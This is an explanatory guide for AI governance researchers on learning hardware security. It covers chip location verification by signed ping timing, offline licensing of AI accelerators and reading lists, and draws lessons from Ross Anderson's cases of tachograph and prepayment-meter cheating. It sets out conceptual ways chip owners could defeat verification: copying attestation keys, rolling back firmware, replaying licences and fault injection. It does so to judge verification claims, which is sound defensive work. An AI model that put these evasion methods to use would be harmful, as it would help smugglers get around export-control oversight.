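# Learning security engineering, cryptography and hardware security for technical AI governance

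## What a governance researcher needs to know about security

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. People in the field identify where intervention is needed, assess whether proposed interventions would work, and design mechanisms for enforcement and compliance.

Much of this work concerns accelerators, the chips that companies build for AI training and inference, such as data-centre GPUs. Governments have some hope of knowing where accelerators go and what they do, because accelerators are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the hardware-enabled mechanisms that might help. These are functions built into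 or around an accelerator that report on its use or limit it. For instance, a chip could sign a record of how much computation it performed, or stop working when its licence runs out.

A mechanism that reports on how AI hardware is used provides a verification claim, which is a statement that some evidence (a signed report, a measurement, a log) shows how the hardware was or was not used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording a cluster's inputs and outputs, uses the standard names "prover" and "verifier" for the two sides. The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks whether the prover could have tampered with the evidence and whether the claim is accurate and internally consistent.

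Preventing tampering is a security problem, but an unusual one. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out, chip designers have mostly worked to protect the user's secrets from outsiders. When a regulator wants to monitor the chip, the user may be the attacker. That attacker owns the chip, can examine it in a laboratory, and may have a government's funding. A chip marketed as "secure" may offer little protection against its own owner, and a governance researcher without security training can easily miss this.

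### Six terms

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, how much they can spend and what they want. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) borrows a scale with three levels of attacker. Minimally adversarial actors spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. The report gives US technology companies as an example. Covertly adversarial actors, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial actors, such as rogue states, spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A mechanism that is adequate against a shell company can be useless against an intelligence agency.

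The root of trust is the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly and that all other checks depend on. According to hardware security material from Tampere University, such a component either cannot be verified at all or is verified at a lower level of the design. The material uses secure key storage as an example. A protocol designer treats the storage as a black box that keeps a key secret. The hardware designer has to ask what type of memory it uses, which wires carry the key, what else can read the key, and whether it leaks.

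Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use, emissions or shared hardware rather than through the intended output. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings to cause an error useful to the attacker.

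Governance researchers already work directly on security. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a survey of side channels in untrusted data centres in May 2026 and a study of trusted execution environments (TEEs) for AI monitoring in June.

### Four questions

A reader can learn all six definitions in an afternoon and still have no idea whether to believe a particular claim. In what follows, *vocabulary* means being able to follow and use security terms correctly without being able to test a claim made in them. *Judgment* means being able to answer four questions about an unfamiliar verification claim:

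1. What does the evidence establish?
2. What must be assumed?
3. Who could break the weakest assumption, and at what cost?
4. What test would change the answer?

These questions are this reference's own, and nobody has validated them as a measure of security skill. They are meant only for comparing ways of learning the subject. Reading lists, textbooks, open university courses, hardware kits, hacking exercises and short bootcamps all teach the terms, but it is much less clear which of them teach a person to answer the questions.

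### How fast a chip can answer

A simple claim to try them on is that a chip answered a signed challenge so quickly that it must be near a known server. US officials would like such evidence because exported accelerators can end up in China. The chip's GPS position is no substitute, because GPS reception is poor inside a data centre and the signals can be faked. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. Timing is much less precise, with an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km compared with a few metres for GPS at its best, but it is harder to fake and often good enough to tell one country from another.

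The method is delay-based location verification. The verifier runs landmark servers, machines in known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key unique to that chip and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key. Nobody can sign a number before receiving it, so the reply cannot have set off early. If the round trip took time *t* and no signal travels faster than *v*, the distance *D* to whatever produced the signature obeys

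$$D \le \frac{v \, t}{2}$$

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A 10 ms round trip leaves at most 5 ms each way, which allows at most 1,500 km at the speed of light and about 1,000 km in fibre. The verifier can ignore the time the chip spends computing the signature, because it only means that the chip is closer than these limits. If the landmark is in Singapore, the 1,500 km circle covers all of peninsular Malaysia and stops well short of the Chinese mainland. Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers who promote the method, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a short delay lets officials rule out that the chip is further away.

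An attacker with a radio or satellite link can send signals faster than light travels in fibre, so a secure distance bound has to assume the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. But this makes it harder to confirm where honest owners' chips are, because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. Light in fibre takes about 55 ms over that route. In a vacuum, light could travel about 16,600 km in that time, so the bound is more than twice the real distance. Based on trials with real ping times, IAPS expects the vacuum rule to fail to confirm honest owners' chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time. An attacker can also slow a reply on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat any chip they cannot clear as if it were in a forbidden place. That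 deals with deliberate delay, but it also casts suspicion on honest owners with bad network routes.

The landmark timed a signature that anyone with the private key can produce. The 1,500 km therefore bounds the distance to whoever holds the key, which is the distance to the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip.

A cruder way to defeat the location check is to copy the chip's key. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves only a relay in Malaysia, the check still works, because the challenge has to travel to Shenzhen and the signature has to come back, and the landmark times the whole trip. But if the smuggler copies the key onto another machine in Malaysia, that machine can answer on time wherever the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues describe this attack and conclude that the scheme needs private keys that chip owners cannot read.

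The bound also assumes that the landmarks are where the verifier thinks they are and have accurate clocks, that nobody kept a copy of the key at the factory, and that the key is in the part that does the computing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest storing the key in a trusted platform module (a small dedicated security component) or something similar. If an owner could detach that component and leave it behind, the bound would apply to the component rather than the chip. I would still rank the assumption that the owner can't get the key as the weakest, since the owner has the chip in hand and the most to gain.

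A governance researcher needs to know who could break a location verification scheme and how much it would cost them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) note that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute system, which supplies the attestation keys, to withstand advanced physical attacks. They think a well-equipped laboratory could potentially extract the keys, but they did not extract one, so the most important number, the cost, is still unknown. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler must repeat the extraction for every chip moved. If one extraction costs more than the profit on one smuggled accelerator, the scheme deters smugglers even though a state could defeat it.

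Smugglers seem willing to go to some trouble to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in during inspections for machines already shipped to China. A copied key would similarly let one device pass as another in a remote check.

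Tee and Happel propose to drop the key and recognise each GPU by its small manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs between GPUs. Across 24 Nvidia H200s, it matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs every time. But a run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who makes the program 1% faster saves 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, measured along the fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that security depends on nobody speeding up the program or simulating the chip, and that showing this would take repeated rounds of attack and repair. Researchers have tested this assumption much less than the assumption about the key that it replaces.

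One test that could change the answer is to give an independent laboratory some of the chips and a realistic budget, and see whether it can produce a valid signature from another machine. Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that doesn't rely on the key. In random return requests, officials name a chip by serial number and give its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The owner could use a computer with a copied key to answer a ping, but couldn't pass that computer off as the chip at the embassy, provided that the staff there can spot a replica.

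### Where location verification stands in 2026

Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is building its own version, which times messages to servers that Nvidia runs. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while chips are stored in a crate or warehouse, because a chip cannot respond without power and a network connection.

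On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud providers must use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In Nvidia's technical description, a program on the host machine sends data to a cloud service, and attestation checks the GPU's integrity. The software is in large-scale commercial use, but the number of chips covered doesn't show how well it would withstand an owner who attacks the attestation key.

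The law is less settled. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that it was still a proposal in early December, and that several lawmakers wanted to attach such bills to the annual defence bill. The act would not necessarily mandate timing checks. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and reads ping-based checks as one of about four options open to the Commerce Department.

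The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so his account alone is weak evidence, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it easier to believe. However, showing that a chip can report its location does not show whether its owner can forge the report.

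### Two readers of the same claim

A legislator's office might send two researchers a one-page summary concluding that the chips are not in China, since they answer signed challenges from Singapore within 10 ms.

The first researcher knows the vocabulary. She can define attestation, explain why the challenge must be fresh, and calculate the 1,500 km figure. She correctly tells the office that no attacker can outrun light and that GPS spoofing is irrelevant here. Every sentence of her memo is true, and she endorses the claim.

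The second researcher does the same arithmetic, then asks what the landmark timed. He rewrites the conclusion as "whoever holds these keys is within 1,500 km of Singapore" and asks the manufacturer where each key is stored, who has ever been able to read it, and what it would cost an owner to copy one. He may not know how to extract a key himself, but he knows that the answer depends on someone having tried. He recommends that the office treat the pings as a first screen and have a random sample of the chips returned, until an independent laboratory reports what an extraction costs.

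## Reading lists made for AI governance researchers

A newcomer to technical AI governance can start with the recommendations that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published on 9 September 2026. They consist of some tips and two reading lists, one on how to do research and one on earlier work in the field. MIRI calls them its best guess at how to spend the first couple of dozen hours after AI Safety Fundamentals (an introductory course) or something similar.

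The team wrote the lists for its 2026 research fellows. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) described a plan of eight weeks at 40 hours a week, with one week to choose a project and seven to work on it under the team's guidance. Those 320 hours are more than ten times what the reading takes. One project dealt with trusted execution environments, so at least one fellow worked on a security topic with people available to correct mistakes. Anyone who uses the lists now gets the reading without the supervision, because MIRI does not plan another fellowship in the near future, though it invites researchers to get in touch. MIRI also warns that the lists are unpolished and that it may not keep them up to date.

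### What Heim's list contains on security

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* is an older and broader list. Heim last updated it in November 2023 and made minor changes in 2024. It covers compute governance, which means steering AI by monitoring, restricting or widening access to computing power. Its 21 pages cover why computing power matters for AI, who makes and uses the chips, how governments might act on them, and how to forecast AI progress from them. Heim does not expect anyone to read all of it in order.

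Security takes up little of the 21 pages. Under "Hardware-enabled mechanisms" there are two entries, both from 2024: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Under "Hardware Security" there are eight:

- Four are governance works. One is a report on verifying AI arms control, and Heim includes the other three for their passages on secure hardware or hardware-level controls.
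- Three are technical papers on protecting neural networks from unauthorised use.
- One is a technical paper on tracing chips.

The three neural-network papers are about making a stolen model useless. Roughly, the model's owner encrypts or alters its parameters so that it works properly only for someone with a secret key, or only on hardware that holds one. The owner is the victim, and the attacker is whoever copied the model. When a claim is being verified, however, the suspect is usually the chip's owner, who may well own the model too. A lock that the model's owner can open doesn't show a regulator what that owner trained. A beginner could therefore learn a lot about keys and locks from these papers and still come away with the wrong threat model for verification.

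The paper on tracing chips is more relevant to finding smuggled accelerators. Its method relies on a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences and so can identify each chip. Tee and Happel's GPU fingerprints use the same idea.

The "Books" section has one title, *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of semiconductors and the conflicts over them. Near the end, under "Bonus: Information/Compute Security", Heim adds a career review, a forum post and a podcast. He explains that restricting access to computing power won't work if people can hack into a cluster and misuse it. But the list has no security textbooks, security courses or exercises. Heim was compiling a guide to compute governance, so it is too much to expect the "Hardware Security" section to serve as a syllabus. The list's age doesn't explain the omission, since security textbooks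 were already plentiful in 2023.

### The same few works

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends much of the same material. Its career review *AI hardware* lists hardware security, cryptography and cybersecurity among the useful kinds of knowledge. The review's top recommendations for further reading are the CNAS report, the paper *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a podcast interview with Heim, and Heim's list.

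As of December 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, had a unit called *Technical governance approaches*. It allows 1 hour 20 minutes for five core readings, one each on computing power, safety processes at AI companies, the need for technical work in governance, watermarking of AI output, and the science of evaluating models. Two of the twelve optional readings are about computing power, including Yonadav Shavit's proposal for monitoring AI training through the chips. None of the seventeen readings is a text on hardware security.

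| Work | Heim | 80,000 Hours | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* | Overview | Top recommendation | Core |
| *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* | Listed | Further reading | Core |
| Shavit's monitoring proposal | Listed | Further reading | Optional |
| *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS) | Listed | Top recommendation | Absent |
| *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (RAND) | Listed | Absent | Absent |

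Some of this overlap probably exists because the field is small. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time people worked on compute governance with a focus on existential risk, not counting those who forecast AI progress. A group that small can easily end up recommending the same papers. Attacks are a main subject of the RAND paper, but it appears on only one of the three lists. Someone following the 80,000 Hours recommendations would reach it only by opening Heim's list and reading to page 15.

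### Reading for the attacks

Kulp and colleagues discuss two mechanisms that could limit the use of US-designed high-performance chips, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They start with the export-control objectives that such mechanisms might support, then analyse the threats, the attack vectors (ways to defeat a mechanism) and the protections against them.

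A reader can analyze other proposals in the same order. The objective defines what a mechanism has to prove or prevent, and the threats form the threat model. Each attack vector targets an assumption the designer has made, such as that the owner cannot read a key. Each protection replaces that assumption with a narrower one, and the reader has to check whether the narrower one is any safer.

Offline licensing is a good proposal to practise on. It would disable AI chips unless they have an up-to-date licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) presents a version that could be delivered as an update to firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. By the paper's estimate, existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain relatively common hardware security features. Most of the design's security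 depends on those features, but a policy memo might quote the one-year estimate without mentioning them.

Suppose the regulator signs licences that each name one chip and permit a set amount of computation. The firmware checks the signature, counts the computation, and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The attacker is the chip's owner, who wants to keep training without a licence.

The owner could start by writing new firmware that leaves out the licence check. To prevent this, the chip has to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. But the manufacturer also signed the old firmware, from before licensing existed, so the owner could reinstall that to avoid the check. The chip therefore also has to record the newest version it has accepted and reject anything older.

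The owner could instead try to use the same licence twice. The chip must store how much of the allowance it has used, and an owner who can restore that memory to an earlier state gets the allowance back. Storing the record where the owner cannot rewrite it prevents this. The owner could also use fault injection during the licence check, without changing any software, so that the chip continues as if the licence were valid. Signed firmware does not prevent this, because the firmware is genuine but the chip is running it incorrectly.

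Anyone who already has the chips could also avoid the scheme much more easily, by never installing the update. A regulator would have to either make owners install it or accept that the scheme covers only chips sold with the new firmware.

A careful reader can work all of this out on paper. Doing so answers the second of the four questions fairly well, since it lists what must be true: the signature check has no exploitable flaw, the manufacturer's signing key has not leaked, the version record cannot go backwards, and the memory resists tampering. It only half answers the third question. The reader knows that the owner is the likely attacker, but not whether the fault injection takes an afternoon with cheap equipment or a year in a specialist laboratory. The reader also cannot tell whether the list is complete, because nothing on paper would show that an attack is missing.

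As study material, the RAND paper has the same limits. Readers can learn which attacks to consider and which protections people have proposed, but they have to trust that the protections work in a real accelerator and that any judgment of an attack's difficulty is about right. An experienced hardware engineer might object to a particular protection, but a beginner doesn't have the experience to judge it.

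The 2025 survey by O'Gara and colleagues, which Kulp co-wrote, is a useful companion. It came out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. For each mechanism, it covers technical feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions. The open questions help with the fourth question in particular, because a beginner can ask what experiment would settle each one. They also show where vendors or advocates confidently claim more than specialists know.

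### Why start with governance reading at all

Someone who skips these lists and goes straight to a security course might thoroughly test the wrong claim. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the US House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. Through such a loophole, a company in Shenzhen could rent a chip in Singapore that answers every timed challenge correctly with a key nobody has copied. Laboratory work on the key would not uncover this. Someone who has read about export controls is more likely to notice that the claim covers where the chip is but not who is using it.

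80,000 Hours gives another example from the first US controls on chip exports, in October 2022, which restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Nvidia didn't have to defeat a security mechanism, so a researcher looking only for broken cryptography would have missed the problem. Heim's list covers this kind of history well, including the 2022 rules, the 2023 revision and an article on how Chinese firms evade them.

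The lists also help a learner decide which parts of security to study first. Much of the subject, such as phishing or website flaws, has little to do with whether a chip's owner can forge a report. The licensing example requires knowledge of digital signatures, firmware checks, protected storage and physical attacks, which is a manageable start. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* can serve the same purpose, since it is partly meant for technical researchers who want to contribute to the field.

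Heim guesses that a deeper understanding of AI chip architecture is probably not relevant for most projects. That seems reasonable for someone who writes about export policy, but less so for someone who has to find out which part of an accelerator holds the signing key and what else on the chip can read it.

It is hard to say whether this kind of reading develops the judgment needed to find the weak assumption in an unfamiliar claim, because the available evidence is about careers. MIRI reports that, in its experience, promising researchers have spent significant time getting to know the field before they join a fellowship. The reading may have helped make them promising, but it is also possible that promising people read more. 80,000 Hours notes that alumni of BlueDot's Frontier AI Governance course, which takes six days full time, have gone on to work at RAND and other policy organisations.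 But the course selects its students, so their later jobs partly reflect who was admitted.

People may also gain influence well before they gain that skill. 80,000 Hours says that many technical governance roles need less expertise than people assume, and that a single widely read analysis can quickly establish someone as a credible voice. This may well be true, but a widely read memo could also establish the credibility of the researcher who endorsed the Singapore claim without asking where the chips stored their keys. In the same review, 80,000 Hours suggests gaining deeper expertise in hardware or information security, and it warns in its review of hardware careers that the most needed kind comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware.

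## Ross Anderson's Security Engineering

The security textbook most obviously missing from those reading lists is *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020). The late Ross Anderson was a Cambridge professor who worked on bank systems and electricity meters before he taught. He found the existing textbooks too narrow. Security books covered access control in operating systems, and cryptography books covered the theory of algorithms, but he thought a main cause of failure was people using protection mechanisms in the wrong way. The book's 29 chapters cover topics including bank ledgers, burglar alarms, biometrics, phones, copyright and nuclear weapons.

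Anderson teaches largely through examples of systems that people cheated. In a review of the second edition, Groce, of Northern Arizona University, cites the book's treatment of the man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker sits between two parties and passes on or alters their messages. Anderson explains it with a Cold War story about fighter aircraft, where other authors might use a few lines of notation. Groce adds that the story turned out to be untrue, though it is probably representative of what happened in other wars. The story makes the attack memorable, but the book's anecdotes are worth checking before they go in a memo.

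The whole third edition is now free to download. The publisher, Wiley, had insisted that all but seven chapters come off the web from November 2020 to May 2024. Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, later announced that every chapter was available, and *3rd edition of Ross Anderson’s Security Engineering now freely available for download* (Muffett, 2024) linked to the announcement on 15 November. Anderson's page for the book has the chapters, a single PDF, a list of errata and fifteen teaching videos from a class for master's students and fourth-year undergraduates at Edinburgh. The book takes a long time to read, and O'Reilly's online library lists it at 1,232 pages and 43 hours 39 minutes.

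### Nine chapters for checking claims

Someone who assesses verification claims can start with nine chapters, which work well in the book's order. They total about 300 pages, or roughly 11 hours at O'Reilly's reading rate.

| Chapter | First page | Reason to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Who Is the Opponent? | 17 | Covers spies, criminals and insiders, the raw material for a threat model |
| 4. Protocols | 119 | Covers challenge and response, relayed messages and key management, which are the parts of a location check |
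| 8. Economics | 275 | Helps explain why people who could stop the cheating may not want to |
| 14. Monitoring and Metering | 497 | Deals with devices in the hands of people who want a false reading |
| 15. Nuclear Command and Control | 529 | Includes ways to split a key among several holders, useful when states don't trust each other |
| 16. Security Printing and Seals | 549 | Inspectors rely on labels and seals, which smugglers can fake |
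| 18. Tamper Resistance | 599 | Explains what it takes to get a key out of a chip |
| 19. Side Channels | 639 | Covers leaks through power use and emissions, which a learner can later measure in practice |
| 28. Assurance and Sustainability | 1015 | Covers the economics and politics of security certificates |

Chapter 5, on cryptography, is a useful reference for signatures. Chapter 14 is the best choice for a reader who has only one evening.

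Security Engineering includes a chapter on economics. When Anderson wrote up his cases for the first edition, he found that the incentives of the people involved were often central, and in 2002 he helped start a workshop on the economics of information security. Britain's smart electricity meters are a simple example of how incentives can undermine a system. Ministers wanted the meters to save energy, but they put them under the control of retailers, who earn more when customers use more. Better cryptography in the meters would not have changed that incentive. Anderson puts the cost at £20 billion and sees no sign of any saving.

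### How truck drivers beat the tachograph

A tachograph records a truck's speed through the day so that police can check whether the driver exceeded the limit on working hours, typically 8.5 hours a day in Europe. In the older version, a stylus marks the speed on a waxed paper chart that turns once every 24 hours. The driver writes the starting time and place on the chart and keeps several days' charts in the cab as evidence that they personally kept to legal hours.

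In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson breaks down 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators from before digital tachographs were introduced. About 70% of the offences involved no tampering. In about 20%, offenders interfered with the power or signal going to the tachograph, and in about 6% with the tachograph itself. Less than 1% involved purpose-built electronics.

The standard trick among the 70% is ghosting. Dundee and Southampton are about 500 miles apart and the drive takes about 10 hours, so a company that sends one truck each way every day should employ four drivers, but a crooked company employs two. They meet partway, at Penrith, swap trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. Each driver therefore has two charts for every day. If police stop him on the way to Southampton, he shows today's chart from Penrith, yesterday's chart to Penrith, and so on, as though he had slept there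 every other night. Every chart he shows accurately records a truck's journey, but he deceives the police by withholding the others.

Drivers who did tamper mostly tampered with the fuse or the cable. A sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the truck moves, and unscrewing it by about a tenth of an inch stops the pulses, so the truck appears to be parked. Fitters secure the sensor with a wire and a lead seal, and the wire should break if anyone unscrews the sensor. Some fitters took bribes to wind the wire the wrong way round, so that it loosened instead of breaking. An inspector who finds the seal intact therefore still has to trust whoever fitted it. Seals go to workshops rather than to named fitters, which makes it hard to prosecute the person responsible.

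One electronic device was a cylinder labelled as a voltage regulator, fitted into the cable and controlled by a key fob. The first press cut the recorded speed by 10%, the second by 20%, and the third to zero. Police who could not find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because a sealed and apparently accurate tachograph contradicted their radar. The conviction figures therefore probably understate the most successful attacks, and Anderson reports that these devices were believed to be much more common than the 1% suggests.

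### Going digital

From 2006, new trucks in the EU had to have digital tachographs. The driver plugs in a smartcard that holds 28 days of records, and a unit in the vehicle keeps a year's worth. The UK transport department had hired Anderson in 1998 to work out what would go wrong. He concluded in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that the scheme would be extremely vulnerable to large-scale forgery of smartcards and to manipulation of the wider system.

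Much of the later cheating didn't need forgery, because drivers could borrow genuine cards from friends who rarely used them, or get a second card at an address in another country. Ghosting also became easier while both systems were in use, because a driver could record half his day on a paper chart and half on a card, with less risk of showing police the wrong chart.

The EU tried to deal with the key-fob devices by requiring the gearbox sensor to encrypt its pulses. The cheats responded with a box of electromagnets that imitates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor from the real gearbox to the box, then fits a second sensor to the gearbox. The box can pass on all, some or none of the second sensor's pulses. The genuine sensor encrypts whatever it detects, and the tachograph accepts the result, because the encryption shows that the pulses came from the right sensor but not that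 the sensor was on the gearbox. The EU then required an extra motion sensor in trucks registered from 2012.

Overall, Anderson thinks going digital was not an improvement. Nobody has collected figures comparing fraud on the two systems, so his view rests on the opinion of officials, who find the newer cheating devices harder to detect, and on his own conversations with police, inspectors and vendors.

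### Who had a reason to look away

The companies gained from the long hours and often colluded with their drivers. Anderson writes that when the authorities asked for charts and pay records, a suspicious fire might destroy the office. The fitters took bribes to weaken the evidence they were meant to protect.

Governments also differed in how strictly they enforced the limits on drivers' hours. German police were stricter than Italian police, so an Italian driver who normally didn't bother with a chart would put one in before crossing the Alps, while a German driver going the other way would take his out. Once drivers' data was on a company computer in Rome, it was subject to Italian enforcement, until a rule change let German police prosecute Italian drivers for missing records. In Britain, the device produced usable evidence, but officials couldn't act on much of it because foreign drivers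 often ignored a summons to court. In March 2018 the government changed the law so that officials could fine drivers at the roadside for past offences in their records, and the number of fines rose nearly tenfold.

### A meter for computation

Suppose each accelerator counts its operations and signs a monthly total, and a developer uses the totals to show that it trained nothing above a legal limit. The developer could use the truck companies' trick and split a training run between two data centres under two company names, with each part below the limit. Both totals would be correct. To catch this, a regulator would need to know who was using the chips and whether the two jobs were training the same model, and a counter inside a chip can't easily show either.

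The gearbox example suggests that it matters what physical signal a compute meter counts. If the meter infers computation from power use or network traffic, the owner may be able to put equipment between the chip and the sensor. A counter built into the processor is harder to isolate, but it may still miss work done by parts of the chip it doesn't monitor. Checking the signature on the total would not reveal either problem.

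Repairs also create opportunities for tampering. Mechanics have workshop cards for setting up tachographs, and anyone who uses one to wind the clock back two days makes the entries for those days unreadable. A chip manufacturer's service tools could do similar damage to a compute meter, so a reviewer should ask who has them. Drivers can also destroy their own cards with mains electricity and then legally drive for 15 days while they wait for a replacement. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year, so occasional sabotage is hard to prosecute. If an accelerator may keep running when its meter fails, its owner has a reason to make the meter fail. A regulator could count any missing period as full use, though this would penalise owners whose meters failed by accident.

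Anderson also criticises the decision to run the truck's speed limiter from the tachograph, because a driver who only wants to go faster then has to tamper with the device that records his hours. Similarly, if a compute meter also slowed the chip down, owners with no usage to hide would still have a reason to break it.

### Prepayment meters and licences

The offline licensing scheme for AI chips is closer to a prepayment electricity meter, which Anderson helped to design for South Africa. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used the resulting specification. The customer buys a 20-digit number, which is an encrypted instruction to one particular meter to supply, say, 50 kWh. In the early systems the key for each meter came from its identity number:

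$$K_{ID} = \{ID\}_{K_V}$$

Here the braces mean encryption, so the meter's key is its number *ID* encrypted under *K<sub>V</sub>*, a master key held by the local vending machine. The machine can compute the key for any local meter without storing them all. But anyone who steals the machine can sell electricity for all those meters. Thieves did this, and a utility generally had to change the key in every local meter to stop them. A regulator that derived chip licence keys from one master key would face the same risk on a larger scale.

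A token should work only once, but one make of prepayment electricity meter stored only the last serial number entered, so customers could alternate between copies of two tokens and never run out of credit. Another make went to maximum credit when the supply dropped from 220 to 180 volts. Nobody had specified a low-voltage test. Children in Soweto discovered the fault and threw steel chains over the 11,000-volt lines to credit every meter in the neighbourhood, a form of fault injection that required no laboratory. The manufacturer had to withdraw 100,000 meters and nearly went bankrupt.

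Utilities look for theft by comparing the electricity supplied to a group of perhaps 30 houses with the tokens sold to those households. The comparison is noisy because customers hoard tokens and meter readers lie about when they took a reading. Anderson recommends it as a source of leads for investigators and a rough check on the accounts. A regulator could similarly compare a data centre's electricity use with its metered computation to decide where to send inspectors.

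### How strong is "tamper-resistant"?

A compute meter also needs somewhere to keep its signing key. *Tamper Resistance* starts its discussion of evaluation with three classes of attacker that IBM proposed in 1991. Clever outsiders are intelligent, but have moderate equipment and may know little about the system. Knowledgeable insiders have specialist training, access to most of the system and often good instruments. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists and use the most advanced tools. Anderson considers the scheme a bit dated because clever outsiders can now rent advanced tools such as the focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits at a scale of tens of nanometres and rents for about $100 an hour.

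Buyers usually see a certificate rather than an attacker class. The US standard FIPS 140 has four levels for devices that hold cryptographic keys. IBM's engineers had proposed six. Their first three became levels 1 to 3 and their sixth became level 4, which left a huge gap between levels 3 and 4. According to Anderson, attackers can sometimes defeat a level 3 device with a Swiss army knife, while his group never found a way to break the hardware of the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor certified at level 4.

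Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond did break the 4758's software. The device accepted commands from a host computer, and they found sequences of permitted commands that made it reveal keys or bank customers' PINs. The certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware and so gave little assurance against someone who could program the host. Anderson also describes a smartcard whose operating system had a high rating but ran on a chip with no real protection against probing.

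Someone who reads that a certified security module signs an accelerator's reports should therefore check the certification level and which parts the laboratory tested. The module may keep its key safe and still sign a false total that the chip's firmware sends it. Anderson makes a similar point about signing documents with a smartcard, where the signer has to trust the computer to send the card the same document it shows on the screen.

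Vendors can shop around for a lenient testing laboratory. Most buyers can't tell a good device from a poor one, so they choose the cheaper product, which economists call a market for lemons, after used cars. Anderson adds that many organisations want the certificate mainly to show that they were careful. A government that required "certified" compute meters without specifying the attacker they must resist could end up with the cheapest product that passed.

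Anderson's cost figures are more useful than the labels. In 2008 he estimated that breaking a good smartcard could take a year and over $1 million, with no certainty of success. By the third edition, Chinese firms were charging about 30 cents per logic gate to reverse engineer a chip, so copying the design of a smartcard with 100,000 gates cost about $30,000. An attacker pays this once per design, and each copied card then costs only as much as reading out its memory. For a smuggler with a thousand accelerators, the cost per unit matters most. Anderson's figures are for smartcards, though, so applying them to AI chips would require new tests.

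### What a reader still cannot do

In *The Third Edition of Ross Anderson’s Security Engineering*, Schneier (2020) calls the book fantastic, and Groce thinks every software practitioner who is serious about security should read it. Such praise from specialists is good evidence that the content is sound, but it doesn't show how well a beginner can assess a new claim after reading the book.

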